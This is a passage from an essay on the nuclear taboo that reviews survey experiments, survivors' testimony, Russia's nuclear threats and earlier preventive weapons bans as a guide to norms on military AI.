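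Carpenter and Montgomery reran the Iran experiment and reminded some respondents of the ethical and legal norms against attacking civilians. Support for destroying the city fell, and they concluded that these norms constrain American opinion significantly. Vivid descriptions of a nuclear blast's effects have also lowered support in other experiments. The rerun suggests that many people hold the norm but don't apply it until somebody brings it up. In a real crisis, lawyers, allies and journalists would bring it up, though others would keep stressing the soldiers' lives at stake.

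Most of these experiments don't show whether people object to nuclear weapons themselves or only to the number of deaths. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) separated the two with a January 2023 survey of 1,046 American adults. The survey described military strikes and randomly varied their expected civilian deaths, effectiveness and type of weapon to measure the influence of each. Civilian deaths mattered most. But when deaths and effectiveness were equal, respondents preferred cyberattacks, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and, last, nuclear weapons. They often chose a deadlier or less effective strike to avoid a weapon they disliked.

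Someone who cared only about deaths and results wouldn't answer like that, so this is good evidence that people treat nuclear weapons as a separate category. But respondents were still willing to trade their dislike against other things, so it isn't evidence of a taboo in the strict sense. Scholars disagree about whether a taboo has to be that strict. Harald Müller insists that a taboo allows no exceptions, while Carpenter and Montgomery compare the nuclear taboo to the taboo on killing people, which most of us think still exists although it permits self-defence.

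The results also vary a good deal by country and target. British respondents are less willing to use nuclear weapons than American, French or Israeli ones, and surveys in Japan, South Korea and the United States found little support for nuclear strikes on North Korea. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports experiments conducted since 2019 with versions of the Iran scenario, found no general human attitude to nuclear use. It attributes much of the variation to context and personal idiosyncrasy, and warns against assuming that leaders will be predictable in a limited war.

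### Whether public opinion moves officials

Public tolerance for nuclear use matters more if officials take it into account. In *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using 103 members of the British parliament and government employees in policy roles, 420 of them American and 406 British. Each participant played the national security adviser and read a memo about a crisis, made to look classified. Some memos reported a poll in which more than 80% of the public supported a nuclear strike, and others reported that the same share opposed it.

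In one scenario, Iran attacks bases with nerve agents and kills 4,700 of the participant's own troops and 6,100 local civilians. The president or prime minister has already publicly threatened a "devastating nuclear response." The adviser can recommend a nuclear strike, which has a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical weapons, or a conventional strike, which has a moderate chance but causes less collateral damage.

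| Likely to advise a nuclear strike on Iran | If the public opposes it | If the public supports it |
|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% | 57% |
| UK government employees | 26% | 42% |
| UK parliamentarians | 19% | 35% |

The result for parliamentarians fell just short of statistical significance, probably because the sample was so small. Earlier studies of non-nuclear force found effects of similar size, such as 16 percentage points among members of Israel's parliament asked about strikes on Lebanon.

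Public opinion had less influence once the enemy had used nuclear weapons first. In a scenario where North Korea had struck a carrier group and the port of Busan, support for a nuclear reply rose by only 9 to 11 points when participants saw a poll favouring it, and the effect was statistically clear only among British government employees. In a third scenario, Pakistan had used nuclear weapons on Indian troops. The share of American employees who thought India's prime minister was likely to want to retaliate in kind rose from 61% to 82% when they read that Indians supported it. Officials apparently expect foreign leaders to follow the polls even where they are less inclined to do so themselves.

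A third of the American employees would probably have advised a nuclear strike on a country without nuclear weapons even though 81% of the public opposed it, which is hard to reconcile with a taboo among officials. Most of the British parliamentarians, however, would not have recommended the strike even when the public strongly supported it. The polls in the memos were more one-sided than any result from the Iran surveys, so a real president would probably see a more divided public and feel less pressure from it.

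### From a survey answer to a president's decision

People who answer survey questions about a nuclear strike risk nothing by doing so. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticize such scenarios as fictitious and "stripped of real political stakes", and instead built an experiment around Donald Trump's actual statements on nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. Smetana and colleagues studied government employees, who are closer to the people who make nuclear decisions, but these participants came from an online survey platform and only role-played advising a president.

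Politicians are also often more reluctant than citizens to use nuclear weapons, according to studies that came after Press, Sagan and Valentino suggested the two groups might not differ much. Reid Pauly studied American wargames from 1958 to 1972, in which officials and experts played out crises, and found that some players worried about retaliation and about being seen as warmongers. Wargames are closer than surveys to real decisions, because other players respond and people have to defend their choices aloud, although those choices harm no one.

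Surveys of the public may even be the wrong way to look for the taboo, because Tannenwald describes it as something that exists among states collectively, which doesn't require every citizen to feel it. A president might privately agree with the 60% who would approve of bombing an Iranian city and still hold back because he expects other governments to treat his country as an outlaw. A survey of Americans can't measure that expectation. It is better at measuring whether the public would punish a president, and the Iran results suggest that it might not, at least at first. That should worry anyone who relies on the American public to prevent nuclear use, though it is weak evidence of whether a president would give the order.

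### Small, accurate weapons

Goddard and Larkin think the debate has been too crude, because it sets "rational" restraint against "moral" restraint as if each were one thing. They argue that deterrence contains two mechanisms. The first is cost, where leaders hold back because retaliation would do unacceptable damage. The second is credibility, where they hold back because they believe the opponent would really retaliate. In the 1950s Eisenhower threatened massive retaliation against Soviet aggression. The threatened damage was enormous, but critics doubted the threat because carrying it out over a small provocation would have been suicidal. Strategists therefore looked for smaller nuclear options that an enemy might find more credible.

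Moral restraint also has more than one source. People may object to nuclear weapons themselves, which is the nuclear taboo, or to killing civilians, which is almost unavoidable when the weapons are used. The second objection comes from noncombatant immunity, a much older norm. These reasons usually all favour restraint, so it makes little practical difference which is at work, though new weapons could change that.

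The American B61-12 bomb has an adjustable explosive yield of 0.3 to 50 kilotons and may land within five metres of its target. The warhead on a Minuteman III, the main American land-based missile, yields 300 kilotons and typically lands 120 to 200 metres from its target. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people with Minuteman missiles and perhaps as few as 700 with precision weapons. The estimate assumes explosions high enough to limit fallout. They caution that any nuclear weapon used on a city would still be devastating, and that fire and radiation are hard to predict. They argue that such weapons would affect each kind of restraint roughly as follows.

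| Why leaders hold back | What a small, accurate weapon changes | Nuclear use becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of retaliation | A limited strike may seem to invite only a limited reply | more likely |
| Credibility of retaliation | A threat to reply with a small weapon is easier to believe | less likely, unless one side thinks it can disarm the other |
| Taboo | Nothing, since a small nuclear weapon is still nuclear | about as likely as before |
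| Noncombatant immunity | Fewer civilians would die, so the objection weakens | more likely |

Statements by two former American officials illustrate the argument that nuclear weapons have not been used because the consequences would be too severe. William Perry, a former defence secretary, testified in 2017 that he could never imagine recommending a first strike, because it would probably end civilisation. That reason wouldn't apply to a strike that left civilisation intact. The same year James Cartwright, who had commanded the country's nuclear forces, asked himself whether real precision made the weapons more usable and answered, "It could be."

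The survey by Allison and colleagues offers some reassurance, since respondents disliked nuclear weapons even when using them would not increase civilian deaths. The Iran experiment is less reassuring, because if majorities will accept two million deaths to save American soldiers, they are unlikely to object to a strike expected to kill 700.

Goddard and Larkin add that such weapons give new arguments to people who contest the norm. In the 1980s, American Catholic bishops condemned nuclear deterrence because it relied on "mass slaughter". The strategist Albert Wohlstetter replied that this was a reason to build more precise nuclear weapons. Opponents who call nuclear weapons indiscriminate can still get that reply, because an engineer can claim to have fixed the problem. Something similar happened to the norm against assassination. Once drones could hit one person at little risk to the attacker,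 governments defended "targeted killing" as self-defence that spared civilians.

Norm contestation differs from the mechanisms in the table because its outcome depends on who wins the argument, which makes it hard to test. But if officials begin to distinguish "precise" from "indiscriminate" weapons where they used to distinguish conventional from nuclear ones, that is a sign that the taboo is weakening, even if nobody has used a nuclear weapon.

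### The taboo since Russia's threats over Ukraine

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Vladimir Putin has repeatedly used nuclear threats to deter Western governments from helping Ukraine. At the Nobel Peace Prize Forum in Oslo in December 2024, Tannenwald said that Russia was the first country to make repeated nuclear threats to prevent conventional attacks (Miyano 2024, *Nihon Hidankyo awarded Nobel Peace Prize*). She called on governments to reaffirm the taboo and keep stigmatising nuclear weapons. Russia is not the first country to make nuclear threats, though. Tannenwald wrote in 1999 that the United States had seriously considered or threatened nuclear use more often than any other power.

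Threats don't break the taboo as she defines it, because it covers first use and not deterrence, but they may weaken it. E-International Relations' *From Hiroshima to Ukraine* argues that Russian threats have made nuclear options a normal subject of public discussion, but that Russia's continued restraint under severe strain suggests the taboo and deterrence both still work. Putin has warned that Russia would use the weapons to protect "the existence of the Russian state", along with its sovereignty and independence. He is claiming an emergency exception to the rule against nuclear use, not rejecting the rule. In 1996 the World Court found nuclear use generally unlawful but couldn't decide whether that held in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. Putin's claim about the state's existence relies on that undecided case.

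Other governments' reactions have been mostly encouraging. In November 2022 the G20 leaders' declaration, which Russia joined, called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons inadmissible. In Russia itself, Smetana and Onderco found that respondents wouldn't support even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area. But Smetana and colleagues note that many of Moscow's threats appeared only in Russian-language media, perhaps to build support at home for nuclear use. Their experiment suggests that foreign officials might take the threats more seriously if the public came to support nuclear use, though they tested this only with India, a democracy.

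A nuclear taboo and fear of retaliation would both predict Russia's restraint in Ukraine, and nobody outside the Kremlin can yet read the documents that might distinguish between them. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, which makes the war resemble the cases Tannenwald began with, but its backers include three nuclear powers. Russia has had reason to fear their response, as well as the loss of Chinese and Indian goodwill.

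## What survivors' testimony and past catastrophes change

American officials in the 1950s expected people at home and abroad to find another atomic bombing disgusting. One explanation is that survivors had told the world what the first two bombings did to them. The Norwegian Nobel Committee took this view in its *Announcement* (2024), crediting the hibakusha, the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, with contributing greatly to the nuclear taboo. The committee gave that year's Peace Prize to Nihon Hidankyo, the largest Japanese organisation of hibakusha.

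The claim is that survivors' testimony turns an abstract risk into known suffering, which makes repeating it harder to justify morally and riskier politically. For this to work, listeners have to learn or feel something new, and it has to make them less willing to accept a nuclear strike, since people can pity the victims of a bombing and still think it was necessary. Leaders then have to expect that these people will hold a strike against them.

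Tanaka (2024), in *Nobel Prize lecture*, puts the dead by the end of 1945 at about 140,000 in Hiroshima and 70,000 in Nagasaki, and describes how the bomb killed five of his relatives. His account shows that a nuclear explosion can kill slowly as well as instantly. He was 13 and at home, three kilometres from the Nagasaki explosion. Three days later he found one aunt's charred body in the remains of her house, and his grandfather dying of burns. An uncle with hardly any injuries had gone to look for help, but he collapsed at a rescue station and died after a week of high fever.

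### Censorship and official denial

Doctors in Hiroshima saw radiation sickness before they knew what it was. Malloy, in *A Very Pleasant Way to Die*, describes the patients of Michihiko Hachiya, a doctor also injured by the bomb. They vomited and lost their appetite, and eleven days after the explosion many developed small haemorrhages under the skin. The leaders of the Manhattan Project treated Japanese reports of such deaths as propaganda, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told a Senate committee in November 1945 that radiation sickness was "a very pleasant way to die". A US Navy report, by contrast, called the atomic bomb the most terrible agent of destruction known to man.

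Koch and Wells (2019), in *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don't Understand the Consequences?*, argue that Groves and others feared public outrage would make nuclear weapons unusable. If so, the officials with the most to lose from survivors' testimony expected it to turn the public against the weapons. But Slate's *A new chilling secret about the Manhattan Project* (2023) describes Groves misleading Congress first out of ignorance, then out of denial, and finally through deliberate deception. His earliest statements may therefore show only that he didn't believe the reports.

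In Japan, the American occupation authorities kept survivors from speaking publicly for seven years, Tanaka says. The Australian journalist Wilfred Burchett got his report from Hiroshima past the censors by sending it to London in Morse code. In August 1946 the *New Yorker* published John Hersey's *Hiroshima*, which follows six survivors, and the book version sold more than a million copies within six months. The Nuclear Museum notes that the authorities kept the book out of Japan until 1949, so for several years Americans could read survivors' stories more freely than people in Japan could. In 1949 Takashi Nagai, a doctor who had survived Nagasaki, published *The Bells of Nagasaki*, but occupation officials insisted that he add an appendix on the sack of Manila, where Japanese troops had massacred civilians.

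### Castle Bravo and the founding of Nihon Hidankyo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in the Castle Bravo test. The yield was 15 megatons, more than two and a half times what the bomb's designers had expected and about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive debris fell over 7,000 square miles, according to the Nuclear Museum. On Rongelap Atoll, about 110 miles away, it looked like snow, and children played with the flakes (National Security Archive, 2024). The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* reports that more than 230 people had to leave three atolls, and Rongelap became uninhabitable.

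Fallout also covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Daigo Fukuryu Maru* or *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 of its crew developed acute radiation sickness, and the later death of one of them drew reporters from around the world. In Japan, the accident prompted a petition against atomic and hydrogen bombs that gathered more than 30 million signatures in a country of roughly 90 million people. Campaigners held world conferences in Hiroshima in August 1955 and in Nagasaki in August 1956. Survivors at the Nagasaki conference founded Nihon Hidankyo on 10 August, together with victims of the Pacific tests.

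Japan's mass movement began almost nine years after the bombings, when ash fell on a fishing boat and people had to throw away the tuna it had caught. Censorship, which ended in 1952, explains part of the delay. But many of those who signed probably also feared for themselves, since they ate fish and lived downwind of further tests. An explanation of the taboo has to distinguish this fear from sympathy, because people who feared for themselves could oppose nuclear testing without having any moral objection to bombing an enemy.

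Nihon Hidankyo demanded the abolition of nuclear weapons and compensation from the Japanese state, which had started and carried on the war. It has achieved neither. Parliament passed a law on medical care for survivors in 1957 and widened their benefits in 1968 and 1994, but Tanaka says the government has always refused compensation for the dead. Officials honoured the survivors without meeting their demands, even in the country where their testimony was best known.

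### From the test ban to the prohibition treaty

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) records that the 1954 test caused outrage around the world and pressure for such a ban. But the treaty came nine years after the test, and it had other causes too. Nobel Prize Outreach's *An unrelenting opposition to Earth's most dangerous weapons* gives some credit to the American chemist Linus Pauling, who sent telegrams to Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1961 and later sent Khrushchev a draft treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened the American and Soviet governments.

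The terms of the test ban suggest that governments were responding to the harm from fallout. The treaty protected people from fallout by allowing tests only underground, where they spread far less of it, but it did nothing to protect cities from nuclear attack. The arms race went on until the world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons.

Survivors kept speaking about the bombed cities. Nearly 40 members of Nihon Hidankyo attended the United Nations' special sessions on disarmament in 1978 and 1982, and hibakusha spoke at the large European rallies of that period. Their best opportunity came in 2012, when Norway proposed a conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons. Diplomats usually discuss these weapons in terms of security, arsenals and threats. At three conferences, the first in 2013, governments instead considered what an explosion does to people, and survivors were among the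 speakers. Tanaka says that governments took the testimony very seriously and that it led to negotiations on a ban.

On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids members to possess the weapons, help others build them or threaten to use them. Survivors of nuclear weapons helped the campaign for the treaty, much as landmine survivors had helped the campaign against landmines twenty years earlier. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, the coalition behind the treaty, won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize.

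When the Nobel committee honoured survivors of the atomic bombings, the hibakusha, in 2024, it argued that a movement that arose in response to the bombings had gradually made nuclear use morally unacceptable, and that the survivors' stories had a unique part in this. It called the taboo "under pressure", citing new weapons, countries that seemed to be preparing to acquire nuclear weapons, and nuclear threats in a current war. The committee's chair, Jørgen Watne Frydnes, added in *Award ceremony speech* (2024) that the taboo depends on a shared fear of catastrophe as well as on moral outrage. So even the committee does not claim that testimony alone created the taboo. It was also explaining its choice of prizewinner, and it asserted the survivors' influence without trying to measure it.

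### Experiments on vivid accounts

Koch and Wells tried to measure part of that influence. In 2018 they and the polling firm YouGov asked Americans to choose between nuclear and conventional weapons for a strike on a country that was trying to develop nuclear weapons and might one day threaten the United States. Some respondents chose without further information, while others first read what each kind of weapon would do either to the target city's buildings and surroundings or to civilians.

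Among respondents who read no description of the harm to civilians, 22% chose the nuclear strike. Among those who read one, 14% did, a drop of more than a third. Respondents also said whether they would approve if the president chose the nuclear strike, whatever their own preference. Reading the description cut approval by almost half, from 67% to 35%. One respondent who chose the nuclear strike explained that they would rather people died than lingered after a missile attack, which is similar to what Groves had told the Senate 73 years earlier.

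According to the War Prevention Initiative's summary of the full study (2022), people who read about the injuries felt more sympathy for the civilians and were less likely to hold them responsible for their government's actions. They also thought about what a nuclear attack would do to their own country, so self-interest may account for some of the change. In a companion survey, an explicit risk of nuclear retaliation also lowered support. Koch and Wells conclude that the taboo, if it exists, is "fragile", because large numbers of Americans accept a nuclear strike until someone describes the results to them.

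This is good evidence that knowing about the suffering changes opinions, at least in the short run. It is weaker evidence about the effect of testimony, because respondents read a description by researchers and never met a survivor. The stakes were also fairly low, because the enemy did not yet have a nuclear weapon. In Sagan and Valentino's earlier Iran scenario, where American soldiers' lives were at stake, most respondents preferred to bomb the city.

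In *How have A-bomb survivors' testimonies influenced American high school students?* (2018), Hiroshi Takashi analysed questionnaires from 1,014 students who had heard survivors in person through Hibakusha Stories, a New York organisation that takes survivors into schools. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *A-bomb survivors share their accounts with U.S. high school students* (2015) reports that the organisation brought nine survivors to about 50 meetings in 2015. Takashi gives detailed percentages only for the 107 students at two talks at one school.

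| Students who said their views had changed | Talk by Shigeko Sasamori, 2014 (58 students) | Talk by Lee Jong-gun, 2015 (49 students) |
|---|---|---|
| A lot | 9 (16%) | 13 (27%) |
| A little | 29 (50%) | 16 (33%) |

Many of the students who reported a change said they hadn't known the real impact of the bomb. This fits the idea that testimony supplies missing knowledge, but the study can't show much more than that. Students judged the change in their own views just after an elderly survivor had described the worst day of their life, and some may have been polite. There was no similar class that heard a different talk, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to the survivor. A changed view of "atomic bombs and survivors" also needn't mean opposition to a future strike. About a third or more of the students at each talk reported no change.

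In a real crisis, people would hear arguments both for and against using nuclear weapons, so the experiment in Sagan and Valentino's *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (2025) exposed Americans to competing messages. They argue that a message against nuclear use works best if it tells people something new, touches on what they care about and keeps its effect after they hear a strong reply. Most of the messages, including those about law and military effectiveness, had modest effects that the replies largely cancelled. But respondents who read that American nuclear use might set a precedent, and so make adversaries more likely to use nuclear weapons later, became less supportive and stayed so. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from the Stanford centre that Sagan co-directs, adds that moral arguments had much smaller effects than the warning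 about precedent.

Survivors' testimony was not among the messages. It would probably do well on novelty, judging by the students who hadn't known what the bomb did and the respondent who thought nuclear death was quick. Whether it would still persuade people after they heard a counterargument is harder to guess. The obvious counterargument is that a nuclear strike would save more lives than it took, as many Americans still argue about Hiroshima. A survivor's account of burns and fever does not refute that claim.

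Japan provides some evidence about the effect of survivors' testimony, because its people have heard it for decades. In *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020) surveyed 1,333 Japanese people in August 2019. Of those shown no arguments, 75% wanted Japan to join the treaty. Other respondents first read that the treaty would weaken American protection, lacked a proper system of verification, or would damage the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Another group read, falsely, that most people like them opposed joining. Support stayed between 72% and 75% in every group. In a parallel American survey, the arguments about security and verification each cut support by nearly 20 percentage points.

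Decades of testimony may have made Japanese opinion this firm, but Japan also suffered the bombings itself, and its schools and newspapers commemorate them every year. The survey also began on 9 August, the anniversary of the Nagasaki bombing, when the subject was in the news. It shows that opposition to nuclear weapons can withstand argument, but not how much the survivors contributed to that opposition.

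If testimony does change public opinion, it may also influence decision-makers, since the officials Smetana and colleagues tested took notice of polls on a first strike.

### Whether testimony explains the taboo

The dates count against survivors' testimony as the main source of the aversion to using nuclear weapons. Truman stopped the atomic bombing in August 1945, before any survivor could have addressed him. Secretary of State Dulles complained about a taboo in October 1953, five months before Castle Bravo and almost three years before Nihon Hidankyo was founded. Some testimony had reached Americans by then, mostly through Hersey, and it may have mattered. But the organised survivors' movement cannot have caused an aversion that predated it. It may have spread that aversion and kept it alive, which is consistent with the Nobel committee's statement that survivors helped to "generate and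 consolidate" opposition.

Other bombings killed as many people as the atomic bombs without producing a comparable taboo. American incendiary bombs killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo on one night in March 1945. Tokyo also had survivors with burns and dead relatives, yet a few years later American aircraft were burning North Korean cities. Suffering and witnesses were not enough to make firebombing as unthinkable as nuclear attack.

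Defenders of testimony can reply that a norm against bombing cities did develop, only more slowly and with less force. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids armies to treat a whole city as a single target, and when Carpenter and Montgomery reminded people of such rules, support for destroying an Iranian city fell. Defenders can also point out that incendiaries were ordinary munitions with many uses, whereas the atomic bomb was a single new device that people could name and condemn. Radiation was also still making people ill years later and, after Castle Bravo, threatened people who were not at war. These replies are persuasive, but they imply that testimony is not enough by itself. It seems to work when it concerns a distinct weapon that the audience has reason to fear for itself, and the testimony of Tokyo's survivors met neither condition.

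Governments also drew the opposite lesson from the destruction of Hiroshima, that they needed the bomb to deter others from using it on them. Clement Attlee wrote in August 1945 that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was an atomic bomb on another great city, and Stalin made the Soviet bomb programme an emergency priority that month. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons.

A leader can accept a taboo on first use and still want a deterrent. Attlee's own government was building a bomb when he urged Truman not to use one in Korea. Vivid accounts of nuclear death may strengthen deterrence, because people fear a threat more when they know what it means. This makes it harder to credit testimony with the absence of nuclear war, since greater horror could restrain leaders through conscience, fear of public anger or fear of retaliation.

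The record on possession is much clearer. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog note that none of the 122 countries that voted for it had nuclear weapons or an ally's promise to defend them with nuclear weapons. Those countries therefore gave up nothing they relied on. Japan's government attended the opening of the negotiations, denounced them and left. It depends on American nuclear protection, and American officials had pressed it to stay out. Three-quarters of the public, including 72% of the ruling party's supporters, disagreed with the government, but it did not change its policy.

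The campaign replies that the treaty is meant to stigmatise the weapons over many years, including in countries that refuse to sign. The landmine treaty had some of this effect on the United States. There is little sign of it yet with nuclear weapons, since Frydnes observed in 2024 that all nine nuclear-armed states were modernising and building up their arsenals. Testimony has probably helped make nuclear use more shameful, but it has not persuaded any government that relies on these weapons to do without them.

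### As the witnesses die

The number of officially recognised atomic bomb survivors in Japan peaked at 372,264 in 1981, according to *Japan's Population of Atomic Bomb Survivors Falls Below 100,000* (2025). Jiji Press' *Number of Hibakusha Drops to 91,100* reports that 91,105 remained at the end of March 2026, about 8,000 fewer than a year before, with an average age of 86.66. Tanaka expects that within a decade perhaps only a handful will be able to testify.

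First-hand memory is disappearing faster than these figures suggest. Masako Wada, a senior official of Nihon Hidankyo, was one year old when the bomb fell on Nagasaki. Jiro Hamasumi, the organisation's secretary-general, told Mercan (2026), in *Japonya'da nükleer karşıtları, atom bombası mağduru "hibakuşaların" sesinin yeterince duyulmadığını savunuyor*, that his mother was three months pregnant with him when Hiroshima was bombed, and that his father went to work near the city centre that morning and never came back. Wada and Hamasumi can speak from experience about the illness and prejudice that followed, but they must rely on other people for what happened on the day itself.

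Families are also passing on less about the war. Jiji Press' *Fading Family A-Bomb Memories Spur 2nd Generation in Hiroshima* reports that in a survey of 3,630 pupils in the city, 19.8% of those in elementary school had heard about the bombing or the war from their grandparents, down from 38.9% ten years earlier. The share among older pupils also fell by about half. Most grandparents of ten-year-olds are now too young to remember 1945.

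Several groups are trying to fill the gap. An archive project that works with Nihon Hidankyo has spent nearly 15 years preserving testimonies and the movement's records. Fifteen Hiroshima doctors whose parents survived the bombing have written down their parents' stories. Takako Nakamura, 73, began work as a "family testimony speaker" for Nagasaki in February 2026 (DW, *Hiroshima survivors warn against Japan's rearmament*, 2026). Survivors living in the United States have also spoken to Hiroshima schoolchildren online (Niiyama, *August 6 amid pandemic*, 2020).

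Koch and Wells's results are encouraging for such projects because a written description was enough to halve approval of a nuclear strike. At least some of the effect, then, does not require a survivor in the room. Records can also preserve details that contradict comforting beliefs about how people die. But a recording can't answer a student's question or respond to new events. Wada told DW that the present government was destroying the trust Japan had earned by promising never to wage war again, and her words carried weight because she is a survivor. A minister may find the same criticism easier to dismiss when it comes from a descendant. Koch and Wells tested text and Takashi studied live talks, so their results don't show how much is lost when text replaces a live talk.

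Experts disagree about how much this matters for the taboo. In *Hibakusha group receives Nobel Peace Prize* (Diaz-Maurin and Gaulkin, 2024), Sayuri Romei of the German Marshall Fund fears that the loss of first-hand accounts will weaken it. The historian Robert Jacobs is more hopeful that the survivors' message will last, though he says the prize "will not accomplish disarmament". The norm against poison gas has outlived the soldiers of the First World War, which suggests that law and military training can sustain a norm after its first witnesses are gone. But gas has had new victims since, in Iran, Halabja and Syria, who reminded the world what it does, while nuclear weapons have had no new victims in war since 1945.

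Japan will be an early test. Under its three non-nuclear principles, it will not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them onto its territory. About 80% of the public still supported these principles after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. In August 2026 DW reported that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government was considering revising the principles.

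## Can warnings of harm that has not happened create a norm?

The hibakusha, survivors of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, could describe a nuclear attack from experience, but nobody has lived through a catastrophe caused by military AI. People who want to prevent one are therefore asking for a preventive norm, a shared expectation that forbids a weapon or practice before it has done the harm that people fear. Governments have agreed to such norms several times, but they give up nothing when they ban something nobody wants. A better test is whether any government gave up something useful and still held back once the weapon became practical. It also matters whether people already knew of similar injuries, because a familiar injury is easier to imagine.

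### Bombs from balloons, 1899

At the first Hague peace conference, governments agreed not to drop explosives "from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature" for five years. The same conference refused to limit rifles, naval guns or gunpowder. The delegates' arguments suggest that they mostly thought balloons were useless, although *Cabinet* magazine attributes the ban to fear of the air. Unpowered balloons drift with the wind, and when Austria tried to bomb Venice with balloons in 1849, some blew back and exploded over Austrian troops. The American delegate, Captain Crozier, argued that bombs from balloons would hit people with no part in the fighting and bring the attacker "no practical advantage", according to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026). He proposed the five-year limit because he expected the technology to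 improve.

The ban expired in September 1905. By the time governments discussed renewing it in 1907, they had steerable airships, and France, Germany and Russia declined to sign. Cabinet (2003) notes that Britain had been the only European great power to stay out in 1899. Yet Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify the 1907 renewal, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*. Neither had much of a military air programme, and their support for the ban seems to have depended on which countries had airships.

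The renewed ban applied only if every country in a war had signed it. In March 1912 newspapers reported that an Italian airship had dropped a bomb on a street near Tripoli, killing four civilians. *The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey*, an editorial comment in an American law journal, explained that the ban bound neither side because Turkey had signed it but Italy had not. In 1942 the US War Department announced that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed". The declaration has never formally ended, and the Lieber Institute points out that the United States and China are still parties.

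The 1907 conference also extended an older rule against bombarding undefended towns to cover attack "by any means whatsoever". Italy had accepted that rule. It concerned a harm people knew from artillery, and it did not depend on which machine delivered the shell. It didn't stop the bombing of cities either, but lawyers could at least apply it to aircraft that had not been invented in 1899.

### Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967

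The Outer Space Treaty forbids its members to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, which no country had done when the treaty was signed. Some of the danger was already familiar, though. People knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, and in July 1962 an American nuclear test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific damaged several satellites and put out street lights in Hawaii.

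The United States and the Soviet Union gave up little under the treaty. An orbiting bomb passes over its target only at certain times, and its owners would have to maintain it from the ground and bring it down accurately. A missile in a silo is cheaper and easier to control. The treaty did not ban those missiles, although they cross space on the way to their targets.

The Soviet Union also found a way around the treaty. From the late 1960s it deployed a missile that could send a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed a full circuit. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, accepted that this did not break the treaty. The Soviet Union withdrew the system in the early 1980s.

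The ban on putting nuclear weapons in orbit appears to have held since 1967. It now faces a harder test, because American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit. Russia denied this, implicitly conceding that the act would be wrong, but it also vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban. A single explosion could disable many satellites, so a country that relied less on them than its rivals might now find such a weapon useful.

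### Blinding lasers, 1995

A first attempt to restrict blinding lasers failed in the 1970s, when diplomats treated them as one of several "future weapons" and napalm, which was already burning people, seemed more urgent. Sweden and Switzerland revived the idea in 1986, and the Red Cross then held four expert meetings on what lasers do to eyes and to the people who lose their sight. Governments adopted a ban in October 1995.

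Laser weapons were new, but governments and the public didn't need a demonstration of the harm because gas had blinded soldiers in the First World War. Supporters of lasers argued that it was better to blind soldiers than to kill them. The Red Cross replied that the injury was permanent and untreatable, and that no prosthesis could make up for it.

This ban required its members to give up something, though not much. The United States cancelled a rifle-mounted laser in 1995, and China joined although a Chinese company had been marketing a laser that could injure eyes. But armies had other ways to stop enemy soldiers, and they kept the lasers they valued most, which measure distances and guide bombs. Britain and the United States also insisted on a narrow rule, which covers weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness but not accidental injuries or lasers that only dazzle. No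 large-scale use of blinding lasers has been confirmed since, so the ban seems to have held.

The bans on bombing from the air, orbital bombs and blinding lasers show that governments can agree on a rule before a disaster happens. They offer much less evidence that such a rule can restrain a government that badly wants the weapon. The ban on bombing from the air collapsed after airships and aircraft became useful. Orbital bombs and blinding lasers have mostly stayed unattractive, so those bans have not faced the same pressure. Military AI is already useful, so the ban on bombing from the air is the most worrying comparison.

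### Nuclear winter and *The Day After*

Opponents of nuclear weapons have also tried to create a norm by warning of a catastrophe that has not happened. In December 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a study of what they called "nuclear winter". They calculated that smoke from cities burning in a large nuclear war could block enough sunlight to cool the interiors of continents to between −15 and −25°C. Their model was simple and left out the warming effect of the oceans. By 1986 better models predicted milder cooling, and some scientists began to speak of a nuclear autumn. Recent models have again predicted severe cooling and famine, but their results depend on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere, and scientists still disagree about that.

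Nuclear winter gave every nuclear-armed government a reason to fear its own weapons because, if the study was right, even a first strike that destroyed every enemy missile could starve the attacker's people. President Reagan took the idea seriously enough to compare it, in a February 1985 interview, to the cold summer that followed a nineteenth-century volcanic eruption. The next month the Pentagon told Congress that the effect was possible but was no reason to change American strategy, and that the risk strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence. Mikhail Gorbachev recalled in 2000 that the models had been "a great stimulus" to act, but he was speaking long after the event and also had economic reasons to end the arms race.

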